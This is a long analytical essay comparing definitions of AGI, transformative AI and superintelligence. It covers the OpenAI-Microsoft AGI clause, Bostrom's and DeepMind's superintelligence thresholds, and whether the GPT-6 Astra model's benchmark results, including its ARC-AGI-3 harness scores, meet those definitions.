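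A fixed list of occupations becomes outdated because it leaves out work invented after the list was made. A machine could pass even if most people worked in occupations that did not exist in 2016. A fixed list is still better for forecasting, because the question stays the same from when a prediction is made to when it is checked.

### METR's and Amodei's alternatives

METR changes most of the charter's terms. It defines AGI as AI that can automate "the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level", including complex projects that last months. "Vast majority" is a higher bar than "most", and "expert" is clearer than "humans", but leaving out physical work lowers the bar. The clinic's AI covers all three desk jobs, so its range might be broad enough for METR's definition, even though it fails the charter's test when work is measured in hours. This is uncertain because nursing includes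 some mental work, such as deciding which patient needs a doctor, and someone would have to separate that from the lifting and washing.

METR's definition includes months-long projects, which makes it much harder to satisfy than a list of tasks would be. An AI could do better than an expert at every afternoon-long piece of a project and still be unable to run the whole project, because that requires noticing in week six that the plan made in week one was wrong. The definition is also expensive to check, since a fair comparison requires paying experts for months to do the same projects.

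"Automates" could refer to capability or to deployment. METR seems to mean capability, since it lists fields in which AGI "would be capable of automating" tasks and leaves the effect on jobs and wages open.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has "always disliked" the term AGI, according to Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing*, and his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* uses "powerful AI" instead. He meant a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics, programming and writing. It can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and it can work unsupervised on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware used to train it can run millions of copies, each working perhaps ten to a hundred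 times as fast as a person. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. One that made prize-worthy discoveries but could not stay on task for more than a month would meet Amodei's definition but not METR's. A single slow system that did the work of an expert accountant, lawyer or engineer for months at a time might meet METR's definition of AGI, but it would lack the genius, speed and number of copies that Amodei requires for powerful AI. Amodei's last two conditions also depend on how many chips the owner has. A laboratory with a good enough model would still not have powerful AI if it only had enough chips to run a few hundred copies.

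### The clause in the Microsoft contract

Forecasters can use a vague definition of AGI for years, but the parties to a contract may have to decide on a particular day whether it has been met. The agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI is the closest thing to a practical test of the charter's definition.

OpenAI (2019) announced on 22 July that Microsoft was investing $1 billion in it. OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (reprinted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Fortune (2019) reported that the arrangement covered any technology "short of A.G.I." Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI, so a great deal of money might depend on when AGI arrived.

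The contract became public years later, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). This is the charter's definition with "system" in place of "systems". The singular probably rules out the collection of a thousand narrow programs, but the contract's definition is otherwise as open as the charter's.

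When a definition of AGI is open to interpretation, the parties using it can name someone to decide whether it has been met. Until October 2025, OpenAI could decide alone that it had reached AGI, and Fortune reported that year that Microsoft worried it would do so too early. The worry was reasonable, since OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration and the definition's wording would have made one hard for Microsoft to dispute.

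Another way to define AGI by the work it can do is to add a profit threshold. In December 2024, The Information reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, using leaked documents that OpenAI had given to investors. In the passage that Willison quotes, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, a total of about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the report said this was in addition to the requirement to outperform humans at most valuable work. People often repeat the profit requirement as if it were the whole definition.

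Court documents from 2026 make the size of the figure more believable. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's plans from early 2023 had a target return of $92 billion on its early investments in OpenAI, which came to about $13 billion. But that was Microsoft's own target, and it doesn't confirm that AGI depended on a profit figure.

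If the report is right, the threshold made commercial sense, because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay back what it had promised. But it is a poor measure of AI, because profits depend on prices and competitors as well as on what the machines can do. A company with a popular chatbot and no serious rivals could reach $100 billion by earning $10 billion a year for ten years without improving the chatbot, while a company that gave away a system able to do every job would earn nothing from it. The reported wording is also hard to verify. Accountants can check profits, but an "ability to generate" $100 billion is a prediction about future earnings, and OpenAI and Microsoft could have argued about that for as long as about the meaning of "most".

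On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed who would judge whether OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any such declaration it made, but did not name the experts or describe how they would decide. Less would now depend on the verdict, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and include models built after AGI. A positive verdict would still end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments, Microsoft's exclusive rights, and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise end after 2030.

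In the same announcement, Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI by itself. The companies limited its use of OpenAI's technology for this purpose until AGI is declared, and they based the limit on thresholds of computing power, which engineers can measure.

The panel is a more neutral judge, but the question it must decide is no clearer. Gizmodo quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as doubting that AGI "as defined, at least by us in our contract" would arrive any time soon. In a joint statement of 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved were unchanged.

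Two months later, on 27 April, Microsoft and OpenAI amended the agreement again. Microsoft announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and The Indian Express' *How Amazon may have pushed Microsoft into backing OpenAI years before ChatGPT* also reports that the new agreement omits it. The clause's removal is therefore an inference from the companies' wording, supported by press reporting, though the wording is hard to interpret any other way.

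The two companies tried a verbal definition, a judge with a stake in the answer, reportedly a profit threshold, and a neutral panel before they settled on dates. This does not prove that the definition was unusable, because they were renegotiating many other things at the same time and no panel ever had to rule on a case. But they chose dates even though they had good lawyers, a strong financial reason to make the clause work, and almost seven years to do it.

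### Transformative AI

Karnofsky's 2016 post was mainly about a broader idea, transformative AI, which he defined as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under this definition, an AI's abilities matter only for their effects. Narrow systems that ran laboratories and discovered cheap fusion power could be transformative even if they couldn't hold a conversation, while a human-level machine that was too expensive to use might change very little.

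Ajeya Cotra, who worked with him, made this more precise in her 2020 draft report *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*. The growth rate of world output rose about tenfold over the industrial revolution, from roughly 0.1 percent a year to 1 percent. By analogy, she counted software as transformative if using it everywhere it was profitable would raise growth tenfold again, from 2 or 3 percent a year to 20 or 30 percent. At 20 percent a year, the world economy would double in about four years, compared with growing by about an eighth at 3 percent.

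Testing a model cannot establish that it meets Karnofsky's definition, because that also depends on laws, prices, power stations and the decisions of millions of people. The same model could transform the economy within ten years if firms adopted it quickly, or leave life as it was if governments banned it. It would be transformative only in the first case, but every test anyone could run on the model would give the same result in both.

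A ban doesn't affect Cotra's version, because she asks what would happen if people used the software wherever it was profitable. A tester still has to know how much faster the economy would then grow, which depends on how much the remaining human work would limit growth. Economists disagree about that limit even when they agree about what the software can do.

Waiting for the growth figures does not fully settle the matter either. METR traces the definition of AGI as 10 percent growth in the world economy to Nadella, and anyone can look up a growth rate. But China's economy grew at about that rate for three decades without AGI, so someone would also have to show that AI caused the growth. The confirmation would also come late. If software that meets Cotra's definition appears in 2030 and spreads at once, the doubling that confirms it will not be complete until around 2034, and nobody can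 be sure before then that a forecast of "transformative AI by 2030" was right.

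## What counts as superintelligence

Many people who forecast AGI also give a date for superintelligence. To define it, they have to decide which people a machine must outperform, and by how much. Some definitions compare the machine with the best individual experts. Others compare it with large organisations, which is a much higher standard because organisations already do things that no individual could.

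### Bostrom's three forms

In his 2014 book, Bostrom defined superintelligence much as he had in 1998, as an intellect that far surpasses people in nearly every field. He described three forms it could take: speed, collective and quality superintelligence.

A speed superintelligence can do "all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", according to *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a set of reading notes on Bostrom's book. Bostrom's example, reprinted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain. Running 10,000 times faster than a biological brain, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do about a millennium of intellectual work in one working day (eight hours times a million is 913 years). The physical world would seem almost frozen to it.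 At 10,000 times, a teacup that takes half a second to hit the floor would seem to fall for nearly an hour and a half.

EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines the term as a system of many smaller intellects that together perform so well, across many very general fields, that the whole "vastly outstrips" any existing cognitive system. Companies come closest, according to AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent*, but Bostrom reserves the term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any present human group. An example would be a laboratory of ten million AI scientists that did a decade of the world's research in a month. Bostrom's 1998 paper excluded companies on principle. By 2014 his definition allowed groups to qualify, and it excluded existing companies only because they did not perform well enough.

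A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind but much more intelligent in kind. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, compares this difference to the one between people and other animals. A chimpanzee cannot follow a proof in geometry, no matter how much time it has or how many other chimpanzees help. People would likewise be unable to do some tasks that a quality superintelligence could do.

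The three forms have different standards of comparison. Bostrom compares the speed form with one human intellect but the collective form with every existing mind and organisation, so a fast emulation of an ordinary clerk might meet the first standard and fall far short of the second. He thinks the difference matters less in the long run. The forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is good at, but they have the same "indirect reach" because any of them could eventually build the other two. A forecaster still has to say which form the date is for, because building the others could take years.

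*machine learning futures 6* (2016), a critique of the book, questions whether individual and collective intelligence can be separated. It argues that our ancestors became individually intelligent because they needed to model one another to plan together. A modern chemist also depends on other people, through twenty years of schooling and the textbooks and instruments they made, so a machine that outperforms "one chemist" has already outperformed a good deal of collective work.

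### Better than an expert, or better than an organisation

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, defines ASI by comparison with the best individual humans, as Morris and colleagues do at their top level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about superintelligence, uses the same comparison in *Superintelligent*. He requires a system to beat all humans by a significant margin in every cognitive domain, except that it need only play optimally where nobody could do better. Without this exception no machine could qualify, because even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a careful child.

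In *From AGI to ASI*, Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a far higher standard. They use "AGI" for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, while an ASI must outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. As a rough indication of scale, an ASI should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. It should also finish sooner, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. If a task suits one brilliant person better than a large group, the ASI must beat that person instead.

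Counting person-years shows roughly how far apart these two definitions are. If "tens of thousands" means 20,000, the experts put in 200,000 person-years over a decade, while one median person would put in ten. That is a ratio of 20,000 to one, without counting the difference between a median person and an expert. If the machine has one year instead of ten, it must work as fast as 200,000 experts.

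Counting people is a crude measure, because the quality of some work, such as a sonnet, does not rise in proportion to the number of people working on it. The standard is also loose. In their summary, Genewein and colleagues describe ASI as outperforming "thousands" of experts who work for "years". Two thousand experts working for two years put in 4,000 person-years, a fiftieth of the other figure. Genewein and colleagues do not think they need a sharp threshold, because they treat intelligence as a continuum, like the score that Legg and Hutter proposed. They want to explore how AI might move along it. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a forecaster who uses their definition has to pick a number.

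The definition starts the humans with the technology of 2010 to keep the standard fixed. People with better tools can do more, and if they could build an ASI and count its work as their own, no machine could ever outperform them. Genewein and colleagues consider ten years from 2010 too short to build one. History supports this, since by 2020 researchers had got as far as GPT-3, a language model that wrote fluently but was far from an ASI. Karnofsky's fixed list of 2016 occupations serves the same purpose as the fixed date.

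It also makes the comparison impossible to carry out, because no one will assemble 20,000 experts to work for ten years on old computers. The nearest practical test would be a problem that a whole research field has already spent a decade failing to solve.

The range between the median person and the 20,000 experts is very large, and "broad expert-level AI" is a fair name for it. A system as good as the best specialist in every field would be far above DeepMind's AGI but still short of its ASI. Genewein and colleagues accept that a broad system at expert level would "arguably" be a form of superintelligence too, but they make no finer distinctions. This range includes METR's AGI, the top three levels of the framework by Morris and colleagues, and the AI Futures Project's ASI. Someone who forecasts two years between METR's AGI and the AI Futures Project's ASI is therefore predicting a much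 smaller gain in capability than someone who forecasts two years between DeepMind's two milestones.

### Why not define it by human obsolescence?

Genewein and colleagues consider another definition, under which a system is an ASI once adding a large group of humans makes virtually no difference to its performance. This could be a much higher standard than outperforming people. In chess, for example, Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but in 2005 teams of people and computers could still beat strong computers playing alone. If people can still improve an AI's performance long after it has overtaken them, an ASI by this definition might arrive years after a system that outperforms every human organisation.

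They also reject the definition because they think its name is misleading. They argue that humans would be "far from" obsolete even if they had no thinking left to contribute, because somebody would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile. This is a good objection to the word "obsolescence", but the test could be kept under another name. The test also has an advantage, because it compares the machine with and without human help and so doesn't require imagining a workforce from 2010. The higher threshold is the better reason to keep the two definitions separate.

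Genewein and colleagues also avoid defining ASI by particular feats, such as curing ageing. An ASI would still have to wait for slow biological experiments, and it could not play provably perfect chess, because there are too many possible games to search. It might fail at a famous problem yet still be far better than any organisation at nearly everything else.

### Four routes from AGI to ASI

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways in which AI might get from the lower standard to the higher one:

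- Scaling: developers keep increasing computing power, the size of models and the amount of data.
- New paradigms: researchers find substantially better designs or training methods than those behind today's models.
- Groups: many AGI systems organise themselves, or people organise them, into companies, markets or teams that can do more than any member.
- Recursive self-improvement: AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

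Progress could come by several routes at once, but only scaling has a long enough record for forecasters to extrapolate. The group route doesn't require any single member to be smarter than an ordinary person, so it is a good test of what the definitions mean.

### Three test cases

The definitions agree about two of the systems in this table and leave the third unsettled.

| System | Bostrom (2014) | Better than the best individuals at virtually everything | Better than 20,000 experts at virtually everything |
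|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No | No | No |
| A million copies of a median-human system | Only if the group far outperforms every existing organisation | One copy: no. The group: unclear | Only if nearly all work can be divided up |
| A system superhuman in mathematics alone | No | No | No |

Genewein and colleagues explicitly exclude AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, because it can do nothing else. The other definitions exclude it for the same reason, even though it may well outperform an entire research field on this one problem. By 2022 its developers had published predictions for about 200 million proteins, while laboratories had worked out roughly 200,000 structures in half a century.

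The million copies are harder to judge. Each copy is an AGI in DeepMind's sense, and Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of such systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would amount to ASI. But if the copies ran only at human speed, they would still put in ten million person-years in ten years, fifty times as many as the 20,000 experts.

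A million identical copies of a median system would include no experts, whereas a million people chosen at random include about 10,000 who are in the top 1 percent at any given skill. Numbers do not always make up for a lack of experts. In 1999 Kasparov won a chess game on the internet against some 50,000 people, who voted on each move. In an example from the *Superintelligence 5* summary, someone who thought ten times as fast would find a fact online ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one.

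In the discussion below that summary, readers disagree about whether adding minds helps even in science. One claims, from his own count, that important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, about as much as the number of scientists rose, and he blames the way science is organised. Another, who did experiments on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, replies that the easy discoveries had already been made, since each of his experiments had to be much harder than the last. The count is too informal to be strong evidence, and it fits either explanation. Which one is right matters for the copies, because better organisation could fix the problem the first reader describes, but a million extra minds would still have to make harder discoveries if the second reader is right.

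The copies would have one great advantage over a million people. Once one of them had learned chemistry, the others could copy what it knew instead of being trained separately, as Genewein and colleagues point out. They consider it an open research question whether near-identical systems can complement one another as human specialists do. The copies would probably be superhuman at work that divides easily, such as checking a million contracts, but unremarkable at work that depends on a single difficult idea. That would fall short of "virtually all tasks". If this prediction is wrong, getting from AGI to ASI, as DeepMind defines them, might require only enough chips.

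A system that is superhuman only in mathematics is now plausible. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts among the achievements of current AI. Many of the manuscripts are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Even a system that outperformed all living mathematicians together would not be a superintelligence under any definition in the table if it could not plan a holiday or run a shop. It could still have large effects because AI research uses a lot of mathematics. In Bostrom's terms, its indirect reach might be much greater than its direct reach.

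People could recognise superhuman ability in mathematics, because they can check a proof that they could not have found. Nobody has an equivalent check for general ability. Genewein and colleagues say that designing a practical test of general superhuman intelligence, as opposed to a collection of separate tasks, is an unsolved problem. An ASI might therefore exist for some time before anyone could show that it met their definition.

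### How companies and governments use the word

Companies that say they are building superintelligence usually describe its purpose. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, announced that the company was working towards "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that serves people and stays under their control. He placed superintelligence beyond AGI but did not specify how far beyond. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) quotes Microsoft's description of AGI as commonly meaning AI that can "match human performance at all tasks". One of Suleyman's examples was a "medical superintelligence" that would diagnose illness at an expert level. Like AlphaFold, a system that did only this would not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's or DeepMind's sense.

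In a July 2025 letter, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence was in sight and that Meta wanted to give everyone a "personal superintelligence" to help them pursue their goals. The letter does not define superintelligence or set a level of ability. "Humanist" and "personal" describe whom a system serves rather than how capable it is. Fletcher and Khan call companies' definitions of AGI "political instruments" that direct attention to the abilities a company wants to sell, and the same seems true of these two terms.

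The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support. It defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together. The ambiguity hardly matters in a slogan, but it would in a law. A law with the same wording might forbid broad expert-level AI under the first reading and would allow it under the second.

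On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord is voluntary and commits the companies to internal controls, a team to check those controls, outside auditors and a supervising board committee. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) applies these commitments to companies "training and deploying frontier models", so despite the accord's title, they cover a company whether or not its models are superintelligent.

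An executive order issued the same day went further and directed the federal government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. The White House argued that today's systems "far exceed" what people had in mind when the older term came into use. In this usage the word covers the whole field, including its simplest products, so superintelligence already exists. According to Business Standard, the order also calls for a proposed federal definition within 60 days, by 28 November 2026. A definition with a threshold would help forecasters, but it would fit badly with the rest of the order, because most of the software the government must now call super intelligence would fall below it.

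## Whether current systems already qualify as AGI

In September 2026 two prominent executives said that AGI had arrived, both referring to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. Because they named a particular system, anyone can compare its published results with published definitions of AGI.

### What Brockman and Huang said

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he was less definite. He called AGI "blurry" and guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. Fortune (2026) reports that he once expected a single big moment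 but now thinks AGI has come in bits and pieces.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more to come. TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, so Huang had a financial interest in the claim, though that does not make him wrong. But Kahn's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026) reports that he had already said in March that AGI had been achieved, which, if true, means that it did not arrive with Astra.

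The AGI Society, a research organization with its own AGI conference and journal, says in its report *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. TNW links Brockman to OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", but even if he meant that, the phrase does not specify which tasks or which humans.

### One test, two scores

The most often cited result comes from ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's grid puzzles. The agent explores a simple turn-based game without instructions and must work out both the goal and how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation set a human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who finished each level. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with this baseline, so it reflects how much experience the model needs. Chollet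 wanted to measure this, and the percentage of puzzles solved leaves it out.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of scores because the foundation ran Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what information the model can retain between moves.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
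| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit in the model's working memory.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this makes such a difference. In tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the official harness discarded all private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

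Astra's progress over Sol should be measured with the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8 percent. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8 percent with the 99.9 percent Astra scored using the Provider Adapter, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage did too. For comparing Astra with people, the Provider Adapter seems fairer in one respect, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. Hendrycks et al. and Burnell et al. disagree similarly about whether software that makes up for a weak memory counts as part of a system's ability.

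Even the lower score, Astra's 62.7 percent, may be better than an ordinary person's. OpenAI estimates from the records that the average tester would score 48 percent, so when ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the games, it presumably means that at least one person solved each game. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's estimate appears alongside scores for the public games, while Astra's score comes from games that ARC Prize does not publish.

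According to TNW, Nvidia built a software harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 percent to clearing every level. Anyone who calls Astra AGI because it scored 99.9 percent therefore has to explain why Opus 5 with this harness does not qualify.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize calls this a step change and says that Astra has passed human parity on this measure, but it does not claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the world outside them often has neither.

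The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra used actions efficiently, but it was expensive to run. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, which would have paid for about 1,470 human attempts, since testers received about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### Results on work tasks

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores on tests that are more like jobs. On OSWorld 2.0, in which a model operates a computer, Astra scored 72.6 percent, with credit for partly finished tasks, and took about 40 minutes per task. Sol scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. On AutomationBench, a test of professional work, Astra scored 41.4 percent and Sol scored 18.1 percent. Astra also scored 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, another computer-use test, and 40.9 percent on OpenAI's internal data-science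 tasks.

These are large improvements, but the scores are hard to translate into a share of human work. Test designers usually choose difficult tasks, so a score of 41 percent does not mean that Astra can do 41 percent of office work. A typical professional might also fail many of the tasks, but OpenAI lists no human scores for comparison. The figures come from OpenAI, which sells the model, and TNW reports that the company changed five of the published metrics after launch, though not always in Astra's favour.

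Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models from many companies, found more mixed results. Astra scored 61 on its general index, the same as Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to TNW. Astra rated about 80 Elo points higher than its predecessor on long office-work projects, but lower by about as much on a set of tasks weighted by economic value. In Elo, the rating system used in chess, an 80-point gap means the stronger side should win about 61 percent of the time. The firm has since rebuilt the index with harder tasks, so the tie with Sol may be due as much to the old index as to the models. Still, the claim that Astra is AGI and Sol was not requires evidence of a difference in general ability, and this index did not show one.

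Research is a harder test, because the worker has to decide what is worth doing. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published case studies in which AI agents wrote research papers on questions that human researchers had already studied. Those researchers rejected the agents' papers. The case studies came out before Astra, so they don't show whether Astra would do better.

### Astra and the definitions

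In the table below, "not met" means the published evidence points against the claim, and "not measured" means the evidence does not cover what the definition requires.

| Definition | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General ability at any level (Agüera y Arcas) | Met | He counts even the first large language models |
| Emerging AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Met | Systems of about 2024 already qualified |
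| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues), or the median human on most cognitive tasks (Genewein and colleagues) | Not measured | OpenAI's launch results do not rank Astra against people across most tasks |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Not measured | Nobody can calculate the exact score, and there is no human score to compare it with |
| Learning any human skill as efficiently as a human (ARC Prize) | Not measured | Astra learned new games efficiently, but games are only a small part of what people can learn |
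| Ten domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not measured | The paper's scores stop at GPT-5, with 57 percent |
| Ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | Not measured | Burnell and colleagues think that existing tests are not good enough |
| A mind that governs itself (Pennachin and Goertzel) | Not met | Astra works on tasks that people give it |
| Any industrial or military work that needs a mind (Gubrud) | Not measured | The launch results do not cover running a mine or planning a battle |
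| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not met | Astra works through a computer and scores 41.4 percent on AutomationBench |
| Generally smarter than humans (OpenAI's other wording) | Not measured | The phrase specifies no tasks |
| The vast majority of non-physical work at expert level (METR) | Not met | Astra's scores on professional tasks are well below this, and the launch results do not show it completing projects that last months |
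| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Not measured | The launch results do not compare Astra with Nobel Prize winners |
| Ability to generate about $100 billion in profits (reported Microsoft condition) | Not measured | The answer depends on a forecast of OpenAI's earnings |
| Transformative AI (Karnofsky), or 10 percent growth in the world economy | Not met | World output still grows by roughly 3 percent a year |
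| Software that would raise growth tenfold if people used it wherever it was profitable (Cotra) | Not measured | Economists disagree about how much the remaining human work would limit growth |

Ten of the sixteen verdicts are "not measured", so there is too little evidence for a confident yes or no under most definitions. The two definitions that Astra meets are the easiest, and earlier models met them too.

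The conclusions about the charter and METR's definition are less certain than the one about economic growth, because they rely on tests that have no human scores for comparison. Physical work makes the charter's threshold hard to reach, though. If desk work earned 60 percent of all wages, Astra would have to outperform people at more than five sixths of it to do most of the valuable work. Its results on professional tasks do not suggest that it is close to that level.

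Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares the problem of defining AGI to a drive to the Bay Area. A driver leaving New York can head for "the Bay Area" because San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose all lie in the same direction. Near the end of the trip, the driver has to choose a city, and the passengers may find that they wanted to go to different ones. When Goertzel and Pennachin published their book, no machine was close to meeting any of these definitions, and researchers could work towards "AGI" without settling which one they meant. Astra meets some of the definitions and fails others, so whether it qualifies as AGI now depends on which one is used.

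### The case that AGI is here

Some academics reached Brockman's conclusion seven months before he did. In a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they say that AI has reached that level "by reasonable standards", once people compare it fairly with humans and stop favouring the human form of intelligence.

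The most persuasive part of this argument is that it holds machines and people to the same standard. We judge other people's intelligence by what they do, without inspecting their brains, and we do not expect one person to be good at everything. Someone who writes well, programs, speaks several languages and does university mathematics is generally intelligent even if she would be very bad at running a shop. Disqualifying a machine with the same abilities because it cannot run a shop would hold it to a standard that many people would not meet.

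Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas sees a reason to expect generality from language models in particular, which is that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader ability. Predicting the next word well takes knowledge of the world as well as of grammar, and people can ask the model to do an open-ended range of things. People who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess, but he sees no such clean separation between language and reasoning in the models.

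Astra makes the case that current systems are AGI stronger than it was in February. A common objection to language models is that they recombine what they have read, and ARC-AGI-3 was designed to put an agent in games it has never seen. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the research consultancy Forrester, adds that critics keep moving the threshold towards superintelligence. It cites a list of ten tasks from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would treat success on eight of them as strong evidence of generality. Forrester considers several of the tasks beyond human level. If so, failing those tasks would show that a machine is not superhuman, but not whether it is AGI.

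### The case that it is not

Forrester reports that Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Before Astra, Marcus had made a fuller argument with Quattrociocchi and Capraro in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a response to the *Nature* comment. They argue that high test scores are weak evidence of general intelligence because developers train on the tests or similar material, and the resulting models do worse when conditions change slightly. This objection is weaker against Astra's strong results on ARC-AGI-3, because the games were unpublished, but it applies to any claim that success in those games will carry over to a hospital or a law firm.

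They also argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the birds could do it with new photographs, but nobody concluded that they could reason abstractly. In a study of news sources, language models often gave the same reliability ratings as people, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models stayed confident. The second example is more useful because it shows where the difference in process leads to worse behaviour. If a machine behaved as well as a person in every situation, a different process would be a poor reason to deny that it could do the work.

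Quattrociocchi and colleagues are less convincing when they describe economic definitions of AGI as a recent weakening of a term that originally meant flexible competence across many environments. The earliest known definition, Gubrud's from 1997, was already about whether machines could replace people in industry and war.

AGI Society is more cautious and finds the claim unproven rather than false. Its report compares Astra with tests proposed over several decades and finds that nobody has directly evaluated it on many of them. Even for Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, the report has to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with the achievements of another. Within days of the two executives' statements, OpenAI announced a proposed proof for a famous problem about the equations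 of fluid flow, but a more capable internal model produced it, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

Early in 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra disputed a claim that another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, met OpenAI's definition of AGI, noting that it could not run a vending machine at a profit. In her view, AI agents can beat human experts at a single self-contained task but do worse on long, open-ended projects, because they are poor at learning on the job and lack a flexible long-term memory. She sees little value in arguing over the word "AGI" and prefers to forecast a different milestone.

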